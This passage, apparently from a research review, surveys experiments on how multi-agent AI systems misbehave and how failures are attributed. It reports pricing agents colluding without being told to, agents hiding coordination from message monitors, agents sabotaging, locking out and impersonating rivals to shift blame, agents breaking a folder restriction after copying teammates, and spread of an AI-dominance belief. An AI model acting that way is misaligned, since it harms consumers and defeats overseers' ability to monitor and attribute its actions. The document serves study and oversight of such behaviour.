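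It was less clear that firms would ever use Q-learning programs to set prices, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit the result. Language models come already trained, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two pricing agents that ran on them. Each agent saw the prices from every round and the demand for its own product. Its instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise long-term profit. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation, price wars or the fact that its competitor was also a program. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

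Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought the two sellers' combined profit close to what a monopolist would have earned. Agents given the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning about what to charge.

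To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another run that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price, which is good evidence that worry about price wars helped keep prices up. C3 uses the same kind of comparison when it re-runs a team from a chosen message. The evidence for punishment is less direct because it comes from a statistical analysis of the prices the agents happened to set. In that analysis, a low price from one seller tended to be followed by several rounds of low prices from the other, with the response fading over time.

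An August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, for sellers that use different algorithms and for noisy demand. The problem therefore persists with better models, at least in this game.

An investigator looking for the person who decided to keep prices high would find only an instruction to maximise long-term profit, which almost any business might write. Neither agent proposed anything to the other. The record shows which agent set each price, and re-running the simulation shows what influenced it, but the third question of attribution, who is responsible for it, remains open. On that question, a US Justice Department official said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", a remark quoted by Fish and colleagues.

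### Whether a ban on communication would help

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents in August 2026. Each agent faced the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on who would serve which part of the market. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

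Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price when they compete fiercely, and copies of one model may simply pick the same number. The price level distinguishes these cases, but Anthropic doesn't report it. Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues compared prices with the competitive level, so their studies are stronger evidence that agents can collude without messages.

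Sellers can also avoid competition without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with language-model firms that chose how much of several products to sell. The firms remembered previous rounds but could not talk to each other, and they divided the market, with each specialising in particular products. The same paper cites work in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents. These strategies complemented each other and harmed consumers, even though the platform and sellers had made no agreement.

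A ban on private messages therefore can't be a complete remedy. Sellers can also communicate through prices, which customers need to see. A ban might still slow collusion down or make it less stable, particularly among many sellers, but Anthropic's account doesn't include how much higher prices were with the private channel than without it. A ban can also make attribution harder, because agents that use a private channel may leave a written agreement for an investigator to find. Without the channel, the investigator would have to infer any collusion from the prices alone.

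Telling agents not to collude may not be enough either. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that seller agents began to collude tacitly without a communication channel, and that warnings often failed to stop such behaviour while it remained profitable. They recommend changing the environment's rules so that collusion is no longer profitable. In the two-seller example, delaying when each seller sees the other's price would give a seller that undercut the other more days of extra profit before the punishment began.

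### Collusion inside a team that is supposed to cooperate

Sellers in a market have an obvious reason to collude. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, looked for collusion among agents with a shared goal, such as dividing up programming tasks, scheduling meetings or moving patients and supplies through hospitals. In these tasks, a formula gives the value of every combination of choices. The researchers can therefore calculate how much better an agent could have done by choosing differently, which they call its regret. If rᵢ is the reward credited to agent i, xᵢ its choice and x₋ᵢ the choices of the others, then

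δᵢ = max rᵢ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

where the maximum is over every choice x′ᵢ open to the agent. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. Suppose two colluding agents could each have gained 1 point by choosing another task, while each of the other four could have gained 3. The coalition's advantage is 2.

A language model also scores the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The two measures can disagree, so there are four possible results.

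| | Choices favour the coalition | Choices don't favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages suggest collusion** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" |
| **Messages look innocent** | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting any improper use. They tested 19 models and compared each model's results with its results on the same task without the channel. The coalition's advantage rose with the channel for 11 of the 19 models, and the abstract concludes that most models have "a propensity to collude" under this test.

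The paper's statistics don't support such a strong conclusion. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for 11 or more models about one time in three. Averaged over all the models, the advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. The collusion score for messages did rise reliably, by 0.51 points. But a score of 1 means only "very weak hints", and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work.

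Nakamura and colleagues say in an appendix that the effect is mainly in communication. They re-ran GPT-4.1-mini with 50 versions of the task instead of 10 and did find a significant increase in the coalition's advantage. But they had picked that model because its first result was high, and they describe the finding as exploratory. They also acknowledge that a secret channel gives its users more opportunity to communicate, so secrecy may not be the cause. Giving the same two agents an extra public channel would be a useful comparison.

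When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models wrote clearly more collusive messages, and the coalition's advantage rose for 15 models. Their plans still often failed. Agents running on Kimi-K2 plotted in their messages but didn't choose the tasks that would have benefited them, even when they could choose first. In the hospital task, coalitions usually succeeded if they included the agent that controlled supplies, while coalitions of ordinary departments had too few options to achieve much. An operator with limited time would do well to watch the agents with the most control over shared resources.

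These results are evidence against relying on messages alone to detect collusion. A monitor that reads only messages will raise alarms about plans that have no effect and miss agents that benefit each other without discussing it. Nakamura and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models concealed communication inside ordinary-looking messages, so a transcript with no visible signs of collusion can't rule it out. Measuring regret avoids this problem but requires an exact formula for the team's goal and a list of suspected members, and real investigators usually have neither.

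### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also come into conflict when each follows a reasonable instruction. In an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

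All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes by locking the others out of the machine. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, where one agent shut the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all the agents agreed on a way to stop; and runs that never settled.

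With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the peaceful outcomes, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

A run's final outcome doesn't always show what happened earlier. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others and later restored their access. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, although an operator would have lost control of the machine for a time. Some truces also departed from what the users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that seemed neutral but would probably favour it, and the losers abandoned their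 users' instructions.

Some agents disguised their actions as another's. Anthropic reports harmful code that appeared to belong to a different agent, and an Opus 4.6 agent that planned to pass off its own program as a rival's. An investigator who relied on the labels would have blamed the agent being impersonated. This is worse for attribution than the shared service account in the payment example, where the log couldn't distinguish two agents but didn't identify the wrong one. An identity that an agent can edit is poor evidence of who acted, so attribution needs a record that the agents can't control.

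The agents in this experiment had enough access to lock one another out, and Anthropic doesn't report a version without that access. Less access would not have resolved the conflict over the language, but it would have limited what the agents could do about it. Unlike the pricing game, this experiment also suggests a benefit from letting agents communicate, since they need to do so to negotiate a truce.

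### Acting alike without acting together

In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program.

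Copies of one model may choose the same name simply because they have the same preferences. If each copy chooses a particular name 60% of the time, about 18 out of 30 will choose it without communicating. An experimenter could test this explanation by running the 30 agents in isolation. If about 18 still chose the name, communication would not be needed to explain the match.

Containing agents that collude requires different measures from containing agents that act alike because they are similar. Closing a communication channel can stop collusion, but it doesn't stop similar agents from acting the same way, and it may make matters worse. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. They flooded the queue with requests, as often as 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4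 million requests. A shared forum where the agents could agree on turns might have prevented this, though Anthropic notes that it would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

Communication doesn't always lead agents to act differently from one another. In one experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Although the agents could talk, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment, which reduced everyone's reward. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

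### A statistical test for coordination

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) developed a way to test whether agents are working as a group or separately. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

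Agents that behave identically will struggle with this game. If the target is 103, ten identical guesses can never add up to it, because their total is always a multiple of ten. The group will swing between 100 and 110 until some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs.

The test looks for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose a light is on whenever exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time. The position of one switch reveals nothing about the light, but the two positions together reveal everything. The opposite is redundancy, as with two thermometers in the same room that give the same reading. One of Riedl's measures is

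S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and the sum runs over all the agents. As before, I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If S is positive, the group's error predicts the next error better than all the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. The measure can miss synergy, because information that several agents share counts several times in the sum.

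Riedl then compares the real data with shuffled versions. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess. This has little effect if the agents are interchangeable, so a lower score suggests that particular agents had taken on particular roles. Another shuffle shifts the agents' guesses in time, which keeps each agent's habits but breaks the timing between agents. If the score depends on that timing, the group has more structure than a set of agents following separate routines.

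The main experiment used 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Agents in the first condition received only the rules, those in the second also received different personalities, and those in the third received personalities and a one-sentence instruction to think about what other agents might do. The agents' only channel to one another was the feedback on the group's total. All three conditions showed signs of synergy, but only the instruction to think about others made members' guesses reliably carry information about the group's next error.

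Groups in the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often they found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both were more likely to succeed. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as evidence that a group needs both a common direction and different roles. Riedl is more cautious, because synergy, redundancy and success develop together and their effects are hard to separate.

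The test isn't ready for investigating a particular group. Only about 3.5% of the individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the measure above, which is fewer than chance alone should produce. The evidence for synergy appears only when results from many groups are combined, but an investigator with one incident has only one group. Riedl also tested a single task, and some of the measures examine only pairs of agents, so they would miss coordination that needs three or more. Synergy can show that a pattern belongs to the group, but it can't establish intent, because agents may produce such a pattern without planning to.

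### When agents follow their peers

The most interesting result of the Check Point test described earlier is the difference between teammates that urged the agent to open the prohibited folder and teammates that only changed their own behaviour. The results are unreviewed, and Laurmaa ends the account by promoting a Check Point product.

| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder | Runs without this influence |
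|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that opening the folder was worth it | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate promised to comply, then opened the folder | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates did so | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates did so | 98% | 44% |

Direct pressure seemed to make the agent hold more firmly to the rule. Laurmaa suggests that the agent could easily recognise this as pressure, whereas a teammate that first agreed with the rule and then changed its mind seemed to have learned something new. The effect of a single reversal is uncertain, since it raised the rate by 15 points but the two baselines differ by 11 points. The rise from 44% to 98% is much harder to attribute to chance.

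The agent never named a teammate as its reason in more than 400 violations. It gave no reason at all in about 90% of them, so this finding rests on about 40 explanations, which cited an unverified message claiming that someone had lifted the restriction. An investigator who read only the agent's own account would therefore find either no cause or a misleading one, and would need to know which messages the agent had read and in what order. Even with that information, it took repeated runs with different teammates to reveal the influence. One message from the July 2026 incident did mention peers, so agents don't always leave them out.

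In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about a different kind of influence, ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and pass them on. These ranged from a love of whales to the belief that AI should dominate humans. The researchers planted each idea in one agent and used an automated search to find versions that spread well.

In a team of six coding agents, harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. A belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted it sometimes abandoned their work and discussed getting rid of teammates that hadn't joined them, though more dangerous actions were rare.

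The researchers also arranged agents in a chain, where two agents met briefly and kept only their files afterwards. If an infected agent passes an idea on with probability p at each meeting, the idea tends to keep spreading when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. In tests of messages that told agents to take an unwanted action, infected agents passed the message on in about half of their meetings, so slightly more than two meetings each would have been enough to keep it spreading. Many beliefs changed as they spread, however. For example, a belief about American dominance became one about the importance of the computer system the agents were using.

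Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped almost all of the spread. The warning still worked when the researchers searched for new versions of the ideas that could defeat it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the idea. Agents with work to do were also less likely to spread an idea, mainly because they got distracted and forgot. In a simulated social network, ideas did not spread by persuasion alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

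The two findings are compatible. An open request to adopt an idea and pass it on resembles the direct pressure that Check Point's agent resisted, and operators who warn agents tell them to look for exactly that kind of message. A teammate that reports opening a folder makes no request, and neither study tested whether a warning would protect an agent in that case. The result from Papadopoulos and colleagues is therefore good evidence that operators can stop ideas that spread through open requests, but it doesn't show that they can stop imitation as easily.

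Other experiments suggest that the timing and content of an instruction matter. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a simple prior belief could make an agent accept claims from others readily or not at all. Once a belief was established in a group, it was harder to remove than to prevent. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) studied three-player games in which players could gain by acting selfishly. Agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

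An agent that ignored its peers completely would miss useful information. In the hidden-profile tasks, groups failed because they gave too little weight to what one member knew. More sceptical agents would be less likely to adopt a peer's false belief, but also less likely to accept a correction. Operators need agents that can tell good reasons for changing their minds from bad ones, which is harder to write into an instruction than general scepticism.

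### What the simulations leave out

Most of these experiments used copies of one model with similar instructions. This probably makes agreement easier than it would be among agents from different companies, although Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the algorithms differed. The pricing games also leave out many of the things that limit prices in a real market, such as new competitors, customers who negotiate and managers who override a price. Researchers can use data from real markets to test whether prices stay high under these conditions, but it is usually harder to tell from such data why each price changed.

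Other set-ups, like Check Point's tuned task, made the behaviour easier to observe. Papadopoulos and colleagues selected ideas for their ability to spread, and Anthropic gave its agents goals that couldn't all succeed. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Nakamura and colleagues say they didn't measure this.

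The experiments could also understate the risks because most runs lasted only minutes or hours and involved no more than a few dozen agents. Agents that work together for months could build up shared files, habits and reputations, and a person trying to influence them could keep adjusting their approach.

Anthropic also had far better records than most investigators will have. It could recognise disguised code because it held the transcripts of all three agents, including their reasoning. If the agents had belonged to three companies, each company would have had only its own agent's transcript, and the victim's would have contained no evidence of who wrote the code.

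## Tests of methods for finding the agent and step behind a failure

Developers usually start diagnosing a multi-agent failure by reading the transcripts, which is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis. An automated method receives the record of a failed run and must name the responsible agent and the decisive error. Most researchers define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. They test a method by comparing its answers with the labelled causes in a benchmark of failed runs.

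Suppose a company asks a team of agents what it spent on web hosting in 2025. The run has five steps:

1. The planner passes on the question and asks the researcher for the hosting invoices.
2. The researcher opens the wrong folder and returns the invoices for 2024.
3. The analyst adds them up correctly and gets 84,000 dollars.
4. The writer reports that the company spent 84,000 dollars in 2025.
5. The checker, whose job is to compare each report with its sources, approves it.

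The false statement appears in step 4, two steps after the mistake that caused it. Step 2 is the decisive error because the later agents would have produced the right answer if the researcher had opened the right folder. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

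### The first benchmark

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, which has a fixed team of agents, and 126 of CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task. The tasks come from two existing tests of AI assistants and mostly involve finding information and reasoning about it. Experts labelled one agent and one step in each run after several rounds of discussion to reach agreement.

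Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the error. In the first, the model reads the whole record and names the agent and step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the step it identifies as the error, without reading the later ones. In the third, it chooses which half of the record contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. Halving a record of 128 steps takes seven answers, but one wrong answer leads the search to the wrong step. If each answer were independently right 80% of the time, all seven would be right only about 21% of the time.

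The best score was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide that advises developers to keep humans involved in failure attribution. The agent score is well above chance, but random guessing would find the step about as often. Its success rate is 14.4% when the figures Liao and colleagues report for each set of runs are weighted by the size of the set. Guessing does that well because many of CaptainAgent's runs are short.

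### What a fuller record adds

The Who&When records contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. With a similar record for the hosting question, an investigator might not know whether the researcher received the year 2025. If it didn't, the fault might lie with the planner or with the software that passes messages between the two agents.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. It records everything that each call to a language model received and includes a working copy of each system so that others can run it again. The best method tested that did not re-run the systems was an agent that could look through the record and open individual steps. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it found the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the descriptions of the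 system, the scores fell to 54% and 17%.

This comparison uses the same runs, model and method. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a 76% gain for steps, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. They also tried the simple whole-record method on outputs alone. It scored 51% and 16%, close to its results on Who&When with the same model, so TraceElephant doesn't seem to be an easier test.

Re-running the systems helped much less. The method picked up to three suspect steps and repeated the run as far as each one. It then changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked the next three steps. This raised the step score from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about six runs out of 220. Chen, Wang and colleagues stopped after three steps because many runs would have failed later for other reasons, even with the mistake corrected. Their check can show that an agent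 behaves better after a correction, but not that the correction would have made the run succeed. C3, the training method described earlier, tests that more directly by running each alternative to the end.

Early errors were much harder to find. The method located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of Magentic-One's runs, but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrong assumption may cause no visible trouble until later work fails. This is a serious weakness for containment, because an operator would want to find an early error before other agents had built on it.

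### Methods designed for the task

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small, specialised model to score every agent and every step in a record. The model uses earlier steps to help judge whether a step was a mistake, and later steps to help assess its consequences. It also summarises each agent's behaviour from its steps and uses the summary to reassess the individual steps.

ASCon found the right agent in 81% of 790 test runs and the right step in 63%, compared with 75% and 53% for the best earlier method. Those runs came from TracerTraj, the same collection as ASCon's training data. On Who&When, without further training, its scores fell to 46% and 20%. Operators whose agents differ from those in the training data will probably see accuracy closer to the Who&When scores.

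The small model was more useful in combination with a larger one. When Jiang and colleagues gave its scores to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger language model, the larger model's step score on Who&When rose from 22% to 43%. The small model alone also scored well below 43%, which suggests that the two models detect different signs of failure.

Jiang and colleagues also tested ASCon on a benchmark called Aegis-Bench, where several agents in a run may be at fault, each with one of 14 types of error. They report an F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the faulty agents and wrongly names few others. ASCon scored 86 out of 100 for naming the faulty agents but only 32 for matching each one with its type of error, though the previous best on that task was 18. Their formal definition also allows each agent to have several faulty steps, but the step test accepts only one answer per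 run. ASCon chooses its top agent and top step separately, so it can name a step that another agent took.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, follows the error through the record. In the hosting example, it would start from the wrong figure in step 4 and trace it back through the analyst's total and the researcher's invoices to the planner's request. A language model would then go forward through these steps and mark where the error entered, which agents passed it on and where it became visible. EMFA separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. It selects up to four candidates from the two searches, and a language model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

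The table gives the percentage of Who&When runs in which each method found the agent and the step. The last column is the average of the two sets, weighted by size. CHIEF is the strongest earlier method in Liao and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Magentic-One, 58 runs (agent / step) | CaptainAgent, 126 runs (agent / step) | All 184 runs (agent / step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0 / 4.2 | 29.1 / 19.1 | 23.7 / 14.4 |
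| Whole record at once | 48.3 / 5.2 | 59.5 / 15.9 | 56.0 / 12.5 |
| Step by step | 34.3 / 6.9 | 28.3 / 17.8 | 30.2 / 14.4 |
| Halving | 36.2 / 6.9 | 30.1 / 16.6 | 32.0 / 13.5 |
| Whole record at once, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | 58.7 / 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's scores | – | – | 67.4 / 43.5 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 / 29.3 | 68.8 / 45.6 | 69.9 / 40.5 |
| EMFA | 74.1 / 32.8 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 69.0 / 44.6 |

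Step scores have roughly tripled since the first methods, while agent scores have risen by about 13 points. The differences among the best methods are much less meaningful. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the Magentic-One runs is only two runs out of 58, the methods used different language models, and Liao and colleagues took some competing methods' scores from earlier papers. The TraceElephant scores don't belong in this table because that benchmark uses different runs, defines the decisive error differently, and gives the method the correct answer to the task in its main tests.

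EMFA's own tests support the idea of following an error's path. When a language model chose the candidates directly, without the two searches, the step score on the CaptainAgent runs fell from 50% to 29%. But EMFA also uses fixed rules, such as for deciding whether to blame the author of a bad plan or the agent that carried it out. If those rules match the habits of the people who labelled Who&When, they could raise the score without helping much elsewhere. With three newer models, EMFA's step score on the same runs was about 40%, lower than with GPT-4o. A test on another benchmark would help show how much of the improvement carries over.

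### Two definitions of the decisive error

Liao and colleagues use the same definition as Who&When. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the decisive step is

i\* = min { i : Z(run with step i corrected) = 0 }

where the later steps respond to the correction. In TraceElephant, the decisive step is instead the earliest one after which failure is inevitable:

t\* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

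In the hosting example, the first definition identifies the researcher in step 2. The second identifies the checker in step 5, because the team could still have recovered until the checker approved the report. Chen, Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, and they attribute the failure to the verifier. If the hosting team had no checker, both definitions would identify the researcher.

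The second definition needs an extra rule because a later agent could always notice an error by luck, so hardly any failure is strictly inevitable until the run ends. Chen, Wang and colleagues count a chance of recovery only when an agent has the explicit job of checking or correcting the work. Where they place the blame therefore depends on how the designer assigned the jobs as well as on what happened.

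Under both definitions, an investigator must also choose one culprit. In the payment failure described earlier, correcting either agent A's shorter time limit or agent B's deletion of the retry code would have prevented most of the damage. Under the first definition, the investigator would choose A, only because A acted first. Under the second, the investigator would choose B, because the system could still cope until B deleted the code, provided that nobody had the job of testing the changes together afterwards. Neither result shows that one agent was more to blame. Like the but-for test, the first definition may also miss both of two mistakes if each could ruin the run alone.

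Either answer may be useful to a developer. Finding the researcher's mistake could lead to clearer folder names, and finding the checker's could lead to a better check that also catches other errors. A benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark a useful diagnosis as wrong.

### Whether people agree on the labels

It can also be unclear what counts as a mistake. In the hosting example, one person might blame the planner for not repeating the year in its request, while another might expect any competent researcher to read the question.

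For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts independently examined 289 runs. They could mark any number of steps as causes of the failure, and for each one they explained what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code.

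In and colleagues therefore blame the low scores on earlier benchmarks mainly on their single labels, and report that language models sampled several times found many of the causes the experts had identified. The disagreement is good evidence that some answers marked wrong on Who&When were reasonable, but weaker evidence that the models have no difficulty with the task. A method allowed to give several answers has more chances to match one of the experts, and the table above shows that better methods can score much higher even with single labels.

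Annotators agreed more in TraceElephant. Before discussion, its three annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, which gave every run a single label but can't show that the other interpretations were wrong.

People agree more readily on the simpler question of whether a failure on a software task was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators' agreement on this question was 0.929 on a similar scale (kappa). The best automated system, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833 in agreement with people. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to plausible but nonexistent defects in the task. Operators may be able to rely on automated answers to broad questions like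 this one sooner than on automated identification of a single step.

### Whether anyone tested the counterfactual

Calling an error decisive is a claim about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The experts who labelled Who&When judged this by reading the records, without re-running the systems. EMFA's final check uses a language model to make the same judgement, also from the records alone. EMFA's score therefore measures how often its answers match the experts' labels, and both could reflect the same plausible but wrong explanation.

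Methods often define the decisive step by its effect on the outcome but judge that effect from the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe one such method in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that researchers who blame an event in an agent's history should restore the system to the relevant moment, change only that event and let the run continue.

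Researchers can avoid guessing the cause of a failure by creating the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the successful beginning of a run, inserts one error and records the failure that follows. This produced 12,326 labelled failures. *AgenTracer* introduced the TracerTraj labels, which come partly from inserted errors and partly from rerunning failed runs with changes. These labels have a stronger causal basis than an expert's opinion. But inserted errors may look different from natural ones, and a run with one inserted error can't test whether a method recognises a failure that two agents caused together, like the payment failure.

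A replay also has to reproduce the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no study that had measured how closely its replays did so, and they ran a small test to show how a replay can go wrong. They saved a test environment in 24 states and restored several copies of each. The environment's tools failed at random, so they gave every copy the same random seed. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the original run had already used some of its random numbers, while the copies started again from the beginning. Restoring the random number generator to its exact position removed every difference.

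An investigator who checked only that repeated replays agreed with each other would have missed this error. It is less clear how much the error matters in practice, because the final result never changed and the test used a fixed set of actions instead of a language model. Even so, researchers who rely on replays should report how closely they match the original run, since measuring this is easy compared with building the replay system.

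### From failed tasks to real incidents

All of this research concerns agents working together on a user's task. The methods were not designed for agents with different owners, or for an agent that tries to shift blame to another. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, some agents disguised their code as a rival's. A method that traces information through a record would attribute that code to the rival unless it had independent evidence of who wrote it.

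The records are also unusually good. Chen, Wang and colleagues captured every request by placing software between the agents and the language model before the run began. After an incident that involves several companies, an investigator may have only the outputs of some agents and nothing from the others. In the tests with missing inputs, accuracy fell quickly even though the output of every agent was available and truthful.

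In TraceElephant, runs of the two multi-agent systems averaged between 20 and 30 calls to a language model. The longest Magentic-One runs in Who&When had 130 steps. Liao and colleagues found that EMFA's step accuracy held up fairly well on the longer runs, but each length group contained only about ten runs. The formal definitions also assume that exactly one agent acts at a time. When hundreds of agents act at once on different machines, the logs may not show which action came first, in which case an investigator can't identify the earliest error.

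Who&When and TraceElephant count a run as a failure only if the agents did not complete their task, so neither benchmark would include a run in which the agents completed their task but damaged someone else's system. Most of the tasks also have a known correct answer or a set of software tests, which makes the search easier. On TraceElephant, the step score of the best method that does not use re-runs fell from 30% to 26% when this information was withheld. Cases of harm to an outsider usually have no such answer, so the investigator first has to decide what the agents should have achieved without causing the harm.

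## Field data from markets and platforms where automated agents interact

Researchers who study agents in real markets and on public platforms usually see only the agents' actions, such as prices, trades or posts, and not the instructions or software behind them. They also can't re-run events with one agent removed, so they have to infer how an agent works and what effects it had from patterns in the data.

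### Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report each price change within a minute, and comparison websites publish the new price immediately. According to trade publications, pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to the stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used prices from 16,027 stations between 2016 and 2018 to study how the software affected margins (the pump price before tax minus the wholesale price).

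No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden shifts in how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. For each measure, a statistical test picked the week with the sharpest shift. A single shift could have many causes, and 13,133 stations had at least one, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if two of the three measures had their sharpest shifts within four weeks of each other. That left 3,323 stations, about a fifth of the total. More than half of them appeared to have adopted the software in the spring or summer of 2017.

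Stations that buy such software may also be better managed or face different competition, so simply comparing them with other stations could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper by offering training or subsidies, and its decision to do so presumably doesn't depend on conditions at any one station.

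The table shows the resulting estimates. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

| Stations | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter with no rival in its postcode | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| Adopter with at least one rival in its postcode | +0.9 | 0.2 |
| Two-station postcode, one adopter | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two-station postcode, both adopters | +3.2 | 1.2 |

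If the software raised margins only by predicting demand or wholesale costs better, margins should also have risen at stations without rivals. The first two rows are weak evidence against this explanation, because the estimate for stations without rivals is too imprecise to rule out a rise of 0.9 cents there too. Postcodes with two stations are more informative, because margins there did not detectably change when one station adopted the software but rose by about 38% when both did. That estimate comes from only about 100 postcodes, and the true rise could be anywhere from about 1 to 5.5 cents.

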